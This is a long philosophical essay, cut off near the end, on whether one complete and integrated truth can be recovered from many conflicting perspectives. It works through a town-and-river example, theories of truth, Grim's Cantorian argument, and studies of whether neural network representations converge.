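# Can one integrated truth be learned from many perspectives?

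## What it means to learn one truth from many perspectives

People who look at the same thing from different positions often make conflicting claims about it. Philosophers have long asked whether a single complete, consistent account underlies such claims. More recently, statisticians and computer scientists have built procedures meant to recover such an account from what many people say. The belief that truths form one system is at least as old as the Stoics. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), traces it through Leibniz, Kant and Hegel to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2024 that "all the true things are connected in the world". The contrary view, that there will never be one complete integrated truth, is also old. A modern religious version appears in The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Truth on Earth*: "In heaven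 there is truth; on earth there are truths."

In this debate, a claim is a statement that someone presents as true. A perspective is the position from which a person or group makes claims, including what they can observe, the concepts they use and what they care about.

### The town and the river

Suppose a factory stands on a river upstream of a town. Residents claim that the lead level in the water exceeds the legal limit, that the factory is the source, that the river is unsafe, and that the factory ought to close. Someone proposes to settle all four claims by collecting what everyone says and combining it. The people whose claims are collected are the population, and the combined result is the aggregate.

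Combining the residents' estimates of the lead level works well if the residents have evidence to contribute. If forty of them test the water with kits, some kits will read a little high and others a little low, so the average will usually be closer to the true level than a single reading. But if all forty kits came from one badly calibrated batch, the average will be off too. This is a shared error, a mistake that many members of a population make together, so combining their answers does not cancel it. And if the residents have no kits and only report their guesses, one competent laboratory sample is better evidence than all the guesses together. The sample is an anchor, evidence about the world that does not come from the population's opinions.

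Deciding whether the factory is the source of the lead requires inference. An angler knows that fish die below the outfall and not above it. A former employee knows which nights the crew emptied the tanks, and a plumber knows that half the old houses drain through lead pipes. None of them has seen lead flow from the factory into the river, so a count of how many blame the factory leaves out most of what they know. A useful aggregate has to fit their testimony together, and the plumber's may matter more than a hundred opinions because the pipes could be another source of lead.

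A mother whose children swallow water when they swim in a river may call it unsafe, while an angler who wades in boots and throws back his catch may call it safe, even if both accept every measurement. "Unsafe" combines an estimate of harm with a standard for how much harm is tolerable. Counting how many people call the river unsafe mixes the two, so the count can't show whether the majority expected more harm or would tolerate less.

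The question of whether the factory ought to close involves wages, health and fairness to the owners. A vote would produce a decision, but philosophers disagree about whether it could also lead to the truth, because some think such questions have no single true answer.

### Four demands in one phrase

"One complete integrated truth" combines four demands that can be met separately, and a person who denies that there will ever be such a truth may be denying only one of them. Queloz's *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes three of them, consistency (no contradictions), coherence (connection through relations of rational support) and comprehensiveness (no gaps), and treats each as a matter of degree. The fourth is that people's claims are enough to discover the truth.

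Consistency is easy to achieve. The claims that the lead level exceeds the limit, that the bridge has four arches and that the baker is left-handed don't contradict each other, but none gives any reason to believe another. People can also make a theory consistent by patching it. Queloz's example is Ptolemaic astronomy, whose followers added epicycles, small extra circles in the paths of the planets, when observations didn't fit.

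Completeness is different from consistency. A ledger that listed every possible claim about the town beside its denial would leave out no truth, but it would be worthless because every line would contradict itself. The laboratory's one-page report is consistent but leaves out nearly everything. A complete truth, a body of truths with none missing, would have to avoid both contradiction and omission.

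Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show what mutual support adds. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains one cross, at the left end of the middle row. Seven truths describe it, including that the cross is not in the first row, not in the third row, not in the third column, and not at the right end of the middle row. If the truth about the third column is removed, a reader can recover it from the others. A cross that is in neither the first row nor the third must be in the middle row, and since it is not at the right end of that row, it is not in the third column.

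An integrated truth is a body of truths that don't contradict one another and that support one another by inference. It can be very small. For example, the seven sentences about the grid don't help us work out who drew the cross, or when. Mutual support also doesn't guarantee truth. Managers who agree on a story beforehand can give testimony that is entirely false, even though every part supports every other part.

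Some truths can't be learned from the perspectives available. Suppose a foreman buried a drum of waste by the river in 1961 and died without telling anyone. The drum's presence is consistent with every other truth about the river, but a survey of the residents won't reveal it, though digging might. Other truths may be out of reach by any method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) lists, among the commonplaces philosophers use to characterise truth, that some truths may never be known and that some may be unknowable in principle. A truth that is easy to learn may also be only a tiny part of the complete truth, such as when the shift whistle blows, which the residents can tell any visitor.

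### Relativism, pluralism and plain error

When the mother says the river is unsafe and the angler says it is safe, one of them may simply be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes the ordinary understanding of disagreement, in which each side finds fault with the other's view and at least one side is mistaken. This is surely the right account of two residents who differ over whether the lead exceeds the limit. It can be right even when neither of them can find the mistake, since the available evidence may not settle the dispute.

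Or they may mean different things. If she means "unsafe for a child who swallows it" and he means "safe for an adult who wades in it", both are right, and anyone can accept both claims once the missing words are added.

A relativist about safety goes further, holding that the same claim, with no words missing, is true relative to one person's standards and false relative to another's, and that no standpoint outside both could settle the matter. Readers have often taken Nietzsche's perspectivism, on which all knowing is knowing from some perspective, as a sweeping relativism. Relativism is attractive because it allows informed and honest people to disagree at length without any of them being wrong, but it makes it hard to say what they disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jussi Suikkanen in which a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences,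 and a follower of Kant dispute whether one may push a man to his death to save five others. Each already grants that the push is right by utilitarian standards and wrong by Kantian ones. If rightness were no more than that, they would have nothing left to argue about, yet they still argue. Harvey Siegel adds that "true for me" is difficult to tell apart from "I believe it".

Plato raised another objection to relativism. Protagoras taught that things are for each person as they appear to that person, so he must accept as true his opponents' belief that his doctrine is false. Someone who is a relativist only about safety or morals can escape this objection, because their doctrine need not apply to itself. The problem of disagreement seems more serious for anyone who wants to combine perspectives. If "safe by his standards, unsafe by hers" is all there is to say, we can record who holds which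 standard but have nothing to merge.

Bernard Williams thought that some truths need concepts available only to people who live a certain way of life. Outsiders lack the concepts to state such a truth, but it isn't false for them. Carol Rovane holds that there are bodies of truths that nobody can combine, even though they don't contradict each other, because the truths in them are not universal. Her example is an Indian traditionalist who believes in a duty to defer to parents and an American individualist who believes there is no such duty. If she is right, integration can fail even when nobody is mistaken and the beliefs don't contradict each other.

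Pluralism about truth is a different thesis, though the name can be confusing. In *A Plurality of Pluralisms* (2013), the philosopher Crispin Wright starts from the old dispute over whether a claim is true because it corresponds to the facts or because it coheres with other claims. Correspondence suits claims about physical objects but fits claims about jokes poorly, since few people believe that facts about funniness exist "out there" to be reported accurately. Wright thinks each side generalised from the area where its theory worked. He proposes that there is one concept of truth and that different properties satisfy it in different areas. For example, "the lead level exceeds the limit" may be true because it fits the state of the river, and "the factory's permit is valid" because it fits a body of law.

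Both would still be true for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism notes that a pluralist about truth can consistently hold that each way of being true holds absolutely if it holds at all. Michael Lynch, another leading pluralist, insists that such a theory must also explain why all these properties count as forms of truth, and Wright agrees. Lynch's answer is that to be true is to have some property that plays the role of truth in the area concerned. The town also needs an answer of this sort, because it reasons from a measurement and a legal limit to a judgment about what ought to happen, and the conclusion would not follow if "true" changed its meaning along the way. So a person can accept several ways of being true and still look for one integrated truth.

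Pluralism about descriptions concerns the different ways people divide up a situation. Hilary Putnam's example is a table with three objects on it, A, B and C. Someone using common sense counts three objects. A logician who treats every sum of objects as a further object counts seven: the three singles, the three pairs and the trio. On a harmless reading, the two people use "object" by different rules, and an account that states both rules can report both counts. On a bolder reading, the two answers conflict and are both correct. This violates the law of non-contradiction, and the usual response is to say that each answer is correct relative to a scheme of concepts, which brings relativism back. If the harmless reading covers every case, one account of the river can include both a chemist's micrograms per litre and an ecologist's count of insect larvae. Scientific pluralists deny that it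 covers every case. They hold that some parts of nature need several accounts that cannot be merged into one.

Value pluralism is a different idea. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to human values, describes it as the view that several moral values can conflict without reducing to a single master value. Pluralists commonly add that these values can't be measured on a common scale. On this view, the town may have real reasons to protect both the river's health and the workers' wages, and the conflict between them need not result from an error.

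Aberdein's *Hybrid Pluralism* (2018) defines a position as a function that assigns exactly one answer to each question, and treats certain positions as admissible. Monism holds if each question receives the same answer in every admissible position. Pluralism holds if at least one question receives different answers in different admissible positions. (This differs from a "syncretist" position, which would give one question several answers jointly.) Suppose the town has two admissible positions. Both assign "yes" to the questions of lead, source and safety, but one assigns "yes" to closure and the other "no". Aberdein calls this mixture of questions with one answer and questions with several "hybrid pluralism", and finds it an attractive middle ground between one answer to everything and several answers to everything.

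An aggregate that reported both answers on closure would be a plural aggregate, one that keeps two or more answers to the same question instead of merging them. This definition doesn't specify what makes a position admissible, and most of the disagreement can shift to that question. A relativist will admit whatever is true by some framework. Someone who thinks the residents merely lack evidence will admit whatever the evidence has not yet ruled out, and will expect only one answer to remain in the end.

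### Why agreement is not truth

A consensus-seeking model is a procedure or AI system that outputs what a population agrees on, or what best explains its agreement. It is tempting to call that output the truth. One obstacle is a principle that most theories of truth respect, which Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, calls the Equivalence Schema:

It is true that P if and only if P.

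If P is the claim about lead, then P is true if and only if the lead level exceeds the limit. That condition depends on the water and the limit, not on what the residents believe. If truth were the same as consensus, the residents could bring the river's lead level within the limit just by agreeing that it was.

People can agree on a claim that is false, or disagree about one that is true. If everybody in a town reads the same local paper and it misplaces a decimal point, the whole town may believe the wrong number. A night watchman who was the only person to see a valve open may be right even if nobody else believes him.

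Some claims are true because people agree on them. Market day is Thursday because the town holds it on Thursday, and the legal limit for lead is whatever the responsible authority has set. But whether the river exceeds that limit depends on how much lead is in the water, not on agreement.

Some philosophers still tie truth to consensus. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defines a consensus theory as one on which truth is settled within a community of language users, and favours such a theory for language models, partly because a model without sense organs cannot base its claims on observation. This seems to confuse how a speaker can check a claim with what makes it true. The lead in a town's water is there even if a bedridden resident cannot test for it. Other consensus theories require far more than actual agreement. For Charles Sanders Peirce, the truth is what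 inquirers would agree on in the long run, and a majority view in one town this year falls far short of that. So a consensus theorist of Peirce's kind also needs some reason to trust the agreement of a particular population.

If forty residents test their water for lead separately, with kits from different makers, and get nearly the same figure, the most likely explanation is that the lead level is near that figure. Statisticians formalise this reasoning by positing a latent truth, an unobserved variable that explains why people's answers agree. Despite its name, this variable may not match the actual truth. If the residents had all taken their figure from the same newspaper, a misprint would explain their agreement just as well, and their answers alone may not show which explanation is correct.

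### Two questions

Whether a complete and integrated truth exists is a separate question from whether the claims of a particular population could reveal it. The questionnaire in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate items on whether fundamental truths can be valid for all people in all places and times and whether any individual, group or tradition can possess complete knowledge of truth. A respondent can accept universal truths while denying that anyone can know them completely. The passage from The Rabbi Sacks Legacy comes close to this position, with one truth in heaven and only fragments of it on earth.

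The residents' disagreement about where the town's lead comes from is not evidence that it has no source. But suppose a procedure could draw out everything the residents know, without distortion, and an anchor confirmed all of it. If the river's health and the workers' wages really have no common measure, the procedure might still give no single answer on whether to close the factory, and the cause would not be a mistake by the residents or a flaw in the procedure.

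## The argument that all truths fit together

The journalist Ezra Klein asked Amodei how language models could ever represent the world accurately when the text they learn from has gaps and mistakes. Amodei answered that true things are connected, while lies "are kind of disconnected" from the web of truth. Queloz treats this first as a claim about truth, and only then as one about computers. If facts depend on one another, anyone who knows enough of them can work out some that nobody reported, and can notice when a report doesn't fit the rest. This is probably the best reason to hope that a town could learn one truth from its residents. They will leave things out and make mistakes, but the connections between the things they get right might make up for both.

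### Filling a gap

Rescher's grid, which has a cross at the left end of the middle row, shows how many truths can be removed while the rest still determine the cross's position. His seven truths are that there is exactly one cross and that it is not in the first row, the third row, the second column or the third column, not on a diagonal, and not at the right end of the middle row. Without "not in the first row", the two column truths still place the cross in the first column. The top and bottom cells of that column are on diagonals, so the cross must be in the middle cell. Four of the seven truths imply the other three: there is exactly one cross, it is in neither the second column nor the third, and it is not on a diagonal.

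Rescher holds that any one of the seven truths could be removed and still be inferred from the other six. The truth that there is exactly one cross may be an exception, since the other six could all hold of this cross while a second one was in a corner. The redundancy is also limited, because if we remove both "not in the third column" and "not at the right end of the middle row", the remaining five fit a cross at either end of that row.

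The same kind of inference works on a river. Suppose the factory lets nobody sample its outfall, but the river carries two kilograms of lead a day above the outfall and five below it. If no other lead enters or leaves the river in between, we can calculate that the outfall adds three kilograms a day. This result depends on the surveyor being right that no old drain joins the river along that stretch.

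### Catching a false claim

Connections between facts can also expose a lie. Queloz imagines a detective questioning several witnesses who have agreed to deceive him. Because their stories match, he may believe them at first. But a false story has implications beyond the events it describes, and sooner or later one of these contradicts something he has established beyond doubt. He can then give less credit to everything those witnesses told him, including the parts nobody could check.

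Suppose the factory's managers all testify that the plant was idle on the night the fish died, but the electricity company's records show the pumps running. That contradiction also gives us less reason to believe what the managers say was in the tanks. Liars can prepare for the questions they expect, but each additional fact might contradict their story.

How far does one falsehood reach? The medieval philosopher Walter Burley gave an alarming answer, now known as Burley's principle: from a false claim that might have been true, one can derive any other false claim compatible with it. Take two unrelated truths, P (the lead level exceeds the limit) and Q (the bridge has four arches). Then this is true as well, simply because P is:

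P or not-Q.

If the town comes to believe not-P, that the lead is within the limit, and keeps its other beliefs, it still believes "P or not-Q". It must then conclude not-Q, that the bridge does not have four arches. Q could have been almost any truth, so accepting one falsehood can commit the town to rejecting almost any other truth.

Nobody reasons about bridges like this. A person who stops believing P will also drop "P or not-Q", because P was the only reason to believe it. So falsehood spreads less in practice than the principle implies, but the principle does show that people who swap a truth for a falsehood must also change some other belief or inference. Logic doesn't settle which one. If the town accepts that the lead is within the limit, it has to explain the test kits that read high. It may decide that the kits are faulty, but then it also loses their evidence about the wells.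 This spread also helps the detective, because a falsehood that disturbs many other beliefs is more likely to contradict something he knows.

Queloz thought that the language models of 2024 probably exploited these connections only to a limited extent and indirectly. Developers first trained a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. GPT-3.5, for example, continued "the best type of pet is a" with "dog" 59.49 per cent of the time and with "horse" 0.72 per cent. This training doesn't directly reward consistency, though a model may predict better if it tracks what would be consistent. Developers then trained the model further using model answers that people had selected and ratings that people had given, and raters tend to mark down contradictions. Models of that period still drifted into incoherence in long conversations. Queloz also points out that even a model without this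 weakness could give a consistent answer without having used the connections between facts to reach it. He expects those connections to help less with questions of value, where truths may not form a system at all.

### Peirce's final opinion

An older argument for one truth is based on how opinions change over time. In 1878 Peirce pointed to scientists who measured the speed of light by different methods, some from the movements of planets and moons and others with apparatus on the ground. Their results differed at first but converged as each improved his method. Peirce expected the same of any question that people investigate for long enough, so he could define truth by long-run agreement. He thought investigators converge because of something that their thinking does not affect. A government could also produce agreement by punishing dissent, but Peirce regarded that as a rival to inquiry.

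Nothing guarantees that investigators will converge. They may give up or die out, and evidence can vanish. If nobody recorded a river's height on a certain morning in 1740, further inquiry may never recover it. Two theories might also fit all the evidence that anyone will ever have. Peirce knew about lost facts, and replied that, given how much science has already uncovered, nobody can tell in advance which questions are hopeless. Later he treated convergence more as a hope that inquirers must adopt than as something he could prove. That seems a fair account of why people keep investigating, but it doesn't show that a final opinion exists.

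The speed of light was also a favourable case because the methods used to measure it had different weaknesses. They were unlikely to share an error, unlike test kits from the same bad batch.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can look for this kind of convergence by measuring neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are coming to represent the world in similar ways. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things, and related it to the view that science is converging on truth.

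A representation here is a list of numbers that a network computes for each input, and inputs with similar lists count as close together. The lists from two networks may have different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network placed near which. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest, and for its caption the ten others that a language model placed nearest. The score is the average of

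(number of pairs on both lists) / 10.

A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same, and chance alone would give about 0.01.

Better language models resembled vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also resembled one another more. But the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which means they shared between one and two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

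They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. Imagine a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one sentence, with no two events sharing either. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under ideal conditions, such a network assigns two observations a and b a similarity that equals, apart from a constant,

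log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. The value is high when they turn up together more often than chance would predict. Because pictures and sentences match events one to one, herons appear beside rivers exactly as often in the pictures as in the sentences, and both networks arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found something like this with colours. They recovered roughly the same arrangement from the way colours occur together in images as from language, and it resembled the arrangement that people perceive.

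The proof needs the one-to-one condition, which real data don't meet. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. The paper suggests that when two kinds of input carry different information, their representations can match only as far as the shared information allows. Similarly, however long the angler studies the river and the plumber studies the pipes, neither can learn what the other knows from that alone.

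### What later tests found

In 2026 several groups re-examined the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to try. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the best score many times, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones.

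They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a global measure, which compares the similarities among all inputs at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

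Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that even the neighbours match closely. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbours because there is nothing better to pick. Given millions of options, a vision model may return cars in the same pose as the one in the photograph, while a language model returns captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the average fraction of the ten nearest items that a vision model and a language model shared fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one shared item for every twelve pictures. Pairs of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The language–vision score held steady when they counted the nearest one per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad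 categories but arrange the detail differently.

Part of the fall comes from how agreement is measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so a larger collection tests for finer agreement. This helps to explain why the studies disagree, but the fall still counts against the strong hypothesis, because two identical representations would match at every scale. In the paper's test, the language–vision score fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384, while the score for two language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly changed.

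Shi and colleagues raised a more serious problem for Gröger and colleagues' correction. The amount it subtracts depends on the layers with the highest chance score, and that score can grow with model size. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and the global measure into −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at fixed depths and prepared the data as the original study had, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They also re-examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), whose evidence for a shared large-scale structure comes from the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. About 88 per cent of the links that two models shared merely joined an input to its nearest neighbour. On this evidence, nobody has yet shown whether representations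 converge overall.

Researchers also disagree about how a model's ability affects alignment. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment with vision levelled off among recent ones, even as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. The correlation between alignment and scores on a knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, 0.66 with detailed human-written descriptions, and 0.59 when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical problems. The best alignment scores between language and vision models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But this study also used collections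 of 1,024 pairs, so it doesn't overturn the finding about fine detail.

### One world or shared material

If the match on broad categories is real, it could arise because one world lies behind all the data, or because developers trained the networks on much the same material. Koepke and colleagues think we should expect such a match from overlapping internet data. The language–vision comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because they use ready-made models and don't control how much the training data had in common. Huh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers joined part of a network trained on one set of photographs to part of a network trained on another, and the combination still worked well. So networks can become compatible without training on identical files, although people took both sets of photographs and chose the labels.

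Shared text can't be the whole explanation either. Some of the vision models learned from pictures without captions, so they had no sentences in common with a language model. The match must come from something that pictures and sentences share. That could be the world itself or the habits of the people who make both, who photograph and write about dogs and weddings far more than the sediment under a bridge. Probably both contribute. Researchers could test this better by training networks on material from populations that have had little contact, or by planting different falsehoods in each training set, and checking which similarities remain.

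*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that representations are converging but reports no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that networks may converge on a model of whatever structure generates their observations. If a newspaper's misprint helped generate their training text, they may converge on the misprint too.

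Even a perfect score wouldn't show that two networks give true answers, since it measures only whether they place the same inputs close together. Two models could place "the river is safe" among the same neighbours while one classifies it as true and the other as false. Language models also share many of their mistakes, so agreement between their answers isn't independent confirmation. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and to reflect those biases more accurately. For example, an accurate model of what the residents say would include their prejudices.

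### Why coherence needs an anchor

We can write a second list for Rescher's grid, as if the cross stood at the right end of the middle row. Five of the seven sentences stay the same, and the other two become "not in the first column" and "not at the left end of the middle row". The new list is exactly as consistent as the old one, and a reader can recover a missing sentence from it in the same way. Two of its sentences are false, because the cross is really on the left, but someone has to look at the grid to find that out, since a reader can't tell which list is right by comparing the seven sentences with one another.

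A defender of coherence can reply that the grid is tiny. Seven sentences are easy to keep consistent, while a false account of a whole town has to fit thousands of details. This is a good reply when the details come from independent sources, as the electricity records did, but a much weaker one when the errors have a common origin. Residents who took their lead figure from one misprinted newspaper can agree on it without coordinating. They may then blame the kits for the high readings and hot weather for the dead fish, until everything they believe fits together.

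Queloz allows that two webs of claims may be equally consistent and coherent, and suggests that especially authoritative sources could decide between them. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify those sources, because each web can include its own beliefs about whom to trust. The town needs some evidence whose authority doesn't rest on coherence alone, such as the laboratory sample. Because facts are connected, that one sample bears on the kits, the newspaper and the managers' account of the tanks, and on every claim that people had based on them.

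## Whether a complete account of the world is possible

A laboratory sample can help a town choose between two coherent accounts of its river, but the better account may still leave something out. The philosopher Patrick Grim argues that no account of the world could be complete, even in principle, because however many truths anyone collects, there are always more.

### Why every list of truths is too short

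Grim (1988) begins *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* with Kurt Gödel's proof that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure could list them, then some truth of arithmetic doesn't follow from them. Adding that truth as an axiom produces a new system that misses a different truth. So a person who derived everything they knew from such axioms could never know everything, even if the axioms also covered subjects like chemistry and economics. This leaves open whether someone could know truths in a way that no mechanical procedure matches. Grim's main argument rules out complete knowledge for such a person too, because it doesn't depend on how anyone comes to know anything.

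The argument uses subsets. A subset of a set is any selection of its members, including none or all of them. Suppose the complete set of truths had only two members, L (the lead level exceeds the limit) and B (the bridge has four arches). It would have four subsets, which are the empty one, L alone, B alone, and L with B. For each subset, there is a truth about whether L belongs to it. L belongs to the subset with L alone and the one with both, but not to the empty subset or the one with B alone. None of these four truths was in the original set. Adding them gives six truths, but six truths have 64 subsets, which yield 64 membership truths.

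Georg Cantor proved that even an infinite set has more subsets than members. Suppose each truth in a set has one of the set's subsets as its partner, and no subset is left out. Let D be the set of truths that lie outside their own partners. D is itself a subset, so it must be the partner of some truth d. If d is in D, then d lies outside its partner, which is D. If d is not in D, then it lies outside its partner and so belongs in D. Both cases are contradictory, so D can't be the partner of any truth. In the small example, suppose L's partner is the subset containing only B, and B's partner is the subset containing both. L lies outside its partner and B lies inside its own, so D is the subset containing only L, which is not the partner of either truth.

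A set always has more subsets than members. If there were a set of all truths, there would be a separate truth about each of its subsets, and so more truths than the set contained. Grim concluded that there is no such set, and that no being could be omniscient, because everything an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths. He offered this as an argument "worthy of consideration" rather than as a proof.

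Grim extends the argument to narrower subjects, but only to those that include truths about which truths belong to which sets. The theory of mathematical proof may be one. The chemistry of a river isn't, because the truth that L belongs to a certain set isn't about the water. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a complete account of the river's chemistry.

### Replies to Grim

Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, debated whether anyone needs a set of all truths. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, was willing to give up the set. He pointed out that we understand "every proposition is either true or not true", a claim about all propositions, without first gathering them into a set. He thought a being could likewise know every truth even if the truths formed no set.

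Grim answered that logicians explain the word "all" using sets, and that he could restate his argument with properties and relations anyway. The restated argument needs a property to serve as D, and Plantinga denied that there always is one. If we pair each property with itself, D becomes the property of not applying to oneself, which applies to itself only if it doesn't. Grim replied that D only picks out some of the things we already had, and that there must surely be a truth about those things. Both described their disagreement as a clash of intuitions.

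Plantinga also accused Grim of refuting himself, because the claim "no proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Grim's preferred reply was to assert nothing himself and only show people who believe in a totality of truths that their own beliefs lead to contradiction.

Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and argues against Grim that if we could speak of all things only when they formed a set, then "nothing exists" would not even be false. Lembke also points out that Cantor's theorem is a problem for any very large collection, such as the set of all sets, and that mathematicians have proposed several incompatible ways of avoiding it. The dominant theory has no set of everything, but many of its rivals aim to include one. In a 2008 paper with Nicholas Rescher, Grim accepted that Cantor's theorem doesn't show such totalities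 to be impossible, though Lembke finds him still claiming elsewhere that a totality of truths is provably impossible.

Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, argues that Grim miscounts the truths. Some philosophers hold that two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. "L belongs to the set with L and B" could not have been false, and neither could the other three membership truths, so on this view all four are the same truth, as is "2 + 2 = 4". Grim's procedure then takes us from two truths to three and stops. Grim had tried to block this reply by joining each membership truth to one that could have been false, as in "the lead exceeds the limit, and L belongs to this set". But that sentence is true in exactly the worlds where the lead exceeds the limit, so it is just L again. On this view every theorem of mathematics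 is also the same truth, and Beall admits that many philosophers reject the view for that reason.

Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, denies that truths can be counted. We can count llamas but not water, because half a cup of water is still water and no way of dividing it gives the real units. He thinks truth is like water. A perfectly detailed picture of a llama divides into pictures of its left and right halves, and those divide further, with no division more correct than another. One perfect picture of the world would then contain the whole truth but no particular number of truths, so Cantor's theorem would not apply.

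It's harder to see how a picture could show that the river contains no mercury, or that either the factory or the pipes must be the source. Catterson answers that a picture can express some propositions even if it can't express "not" and "or", and that the pictures he has in mind may resemble the world in structure rather than in looks. The first answer doesn't help anyone who wants a complete account, so the case for one depends heavily on the second, which he only sketches.

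After these replies, Grim's argument still seems to show that no single set can contain every truth, provided that truths are about as distinct from one another as the sentences we use for them. It doesn't show that talk of all truths is meaningless, and it gives no reason to expect contradictions. Grim himself remarks that whatever a person knows must be consistent, because all of it is true. The same holds for every set of truths in his argument. The truths he finds missing are about which truths belong to which sets, and a town doesn't need to know those.

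### Scientific pluralism

Scientific pluralists expect obstacles to a complete account in more familiar fields, such as physics and the study of behaviour. Nietzsche's perspectivism is an older, related view, though he also thought that our idea of a thing becomes more complete as we look at it with more eyes. William James, in *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), suggested that the world may never form a single whole, so that any description of it can be extended with another "and".

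In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Nelson Goodman compared the statements "the sun always moves" and "the sun never moves". Each is true in a suitable frame of reference, but they contradict each other if we leave the frames out. Goodman asked what the sun does apart from every frame. Nobody can answer, and he concluded that there are many right versions of the world and no neutral world behind them. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about counting and geometry. Three objects on a table become seven if every combination of them also counts as an object. One geometer may treat points as the basic parts of a plane, while another builds points out of shrinking regions, and Putnam thought it senseless to ask which describes the plane as it really is.

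These examples may support pluralism less than they seem to, because each version can be translated into the other. A physicist can calculate the sun's motion in one frame from its motion in the other, and a geometer can restate theorems about points as theorems about regions. If people can translate everything in one version into the other, it's natural to think they have one account in two notations, so the pluralist needs a case in which translation fails.

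Nancy Cartwright doubts that the laws of physics apply everywhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she uses Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing around a square in Vienna. Physicists can't predict where it will land. Most would say that the laws of mechanics still govern the banknote and that the wind is just too complicated to calculate. Cartwright thinks this goes beyond the evidence, because physicists mostly confirm their laws in shielded, carefully arranged conditions. She pictures nature as a patchwork in which different laws hold in different places.

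Cartwright's warning about the evidence is fair, but a failure to calculate is weak evidence that no law applies. A coin dropped in the same square lands roughly where mechanics predicts, and it would be odd if the law stopped applying somewhere between the coin and the banknote. Even if Cartwright is right, a single book could describe the patchwork by stating which laws hold where. That book might be complete and consistent, but it would not be well integrated, because a reader could learn little about one patch from the laws of another.

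Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters are more cautious. In their introduction to *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), they leave open whether one complete account could explain every natural phenomenon. They think the question should be settled by looking at the sciences, and they advise scientists not to assume that the answer is yes. Longino's example is research on aggression. Geneticists compare relatives to learn how much of the variation in behaviour goes with differences in genes, and may lump everything else together as "environment". Researchers who study families divide that environment into particular kinds of treatment by parents, and may ignore genes. Each group leaves out or holds fixed something the other group measures as a cause. Nobody can merge the results just by adding them up, because the groups have divided the possible causes differently.

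### Two models of a lead nucleus

The atomic nucleus is a favourite test case because physicists use models of it that seem to contradict each other. The most common form of lead has 82 protons and 126 neutrons in its nucleus. In the liquid-drop model, which Niels Bohr and John Wheeler used in 1939 to explain how nuclei split, these particles jostle one another like molecules in a drop of water. The energy that binds them grows with the size of the drop. Physicists subtract an amount for the particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and another for the electrical repulsion between protons. With further corrections, the resulting formula gives the binding energy of lead to within about one per cent.

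In the shell model, which Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen proposed in 1949, each particle moves almost freely in its own orbit. The orbits come in groups, and a nucleus is especially stable when its protons or neutrons exactly fill a group, which happens when there are 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 of them. The lead nucleus has full groups of both, which explains why its particles hold together slightly more tightly than the drop formula predicts. But the shell model's nearly free orbits conflict with the drop model, in which the particles jostle constantly.

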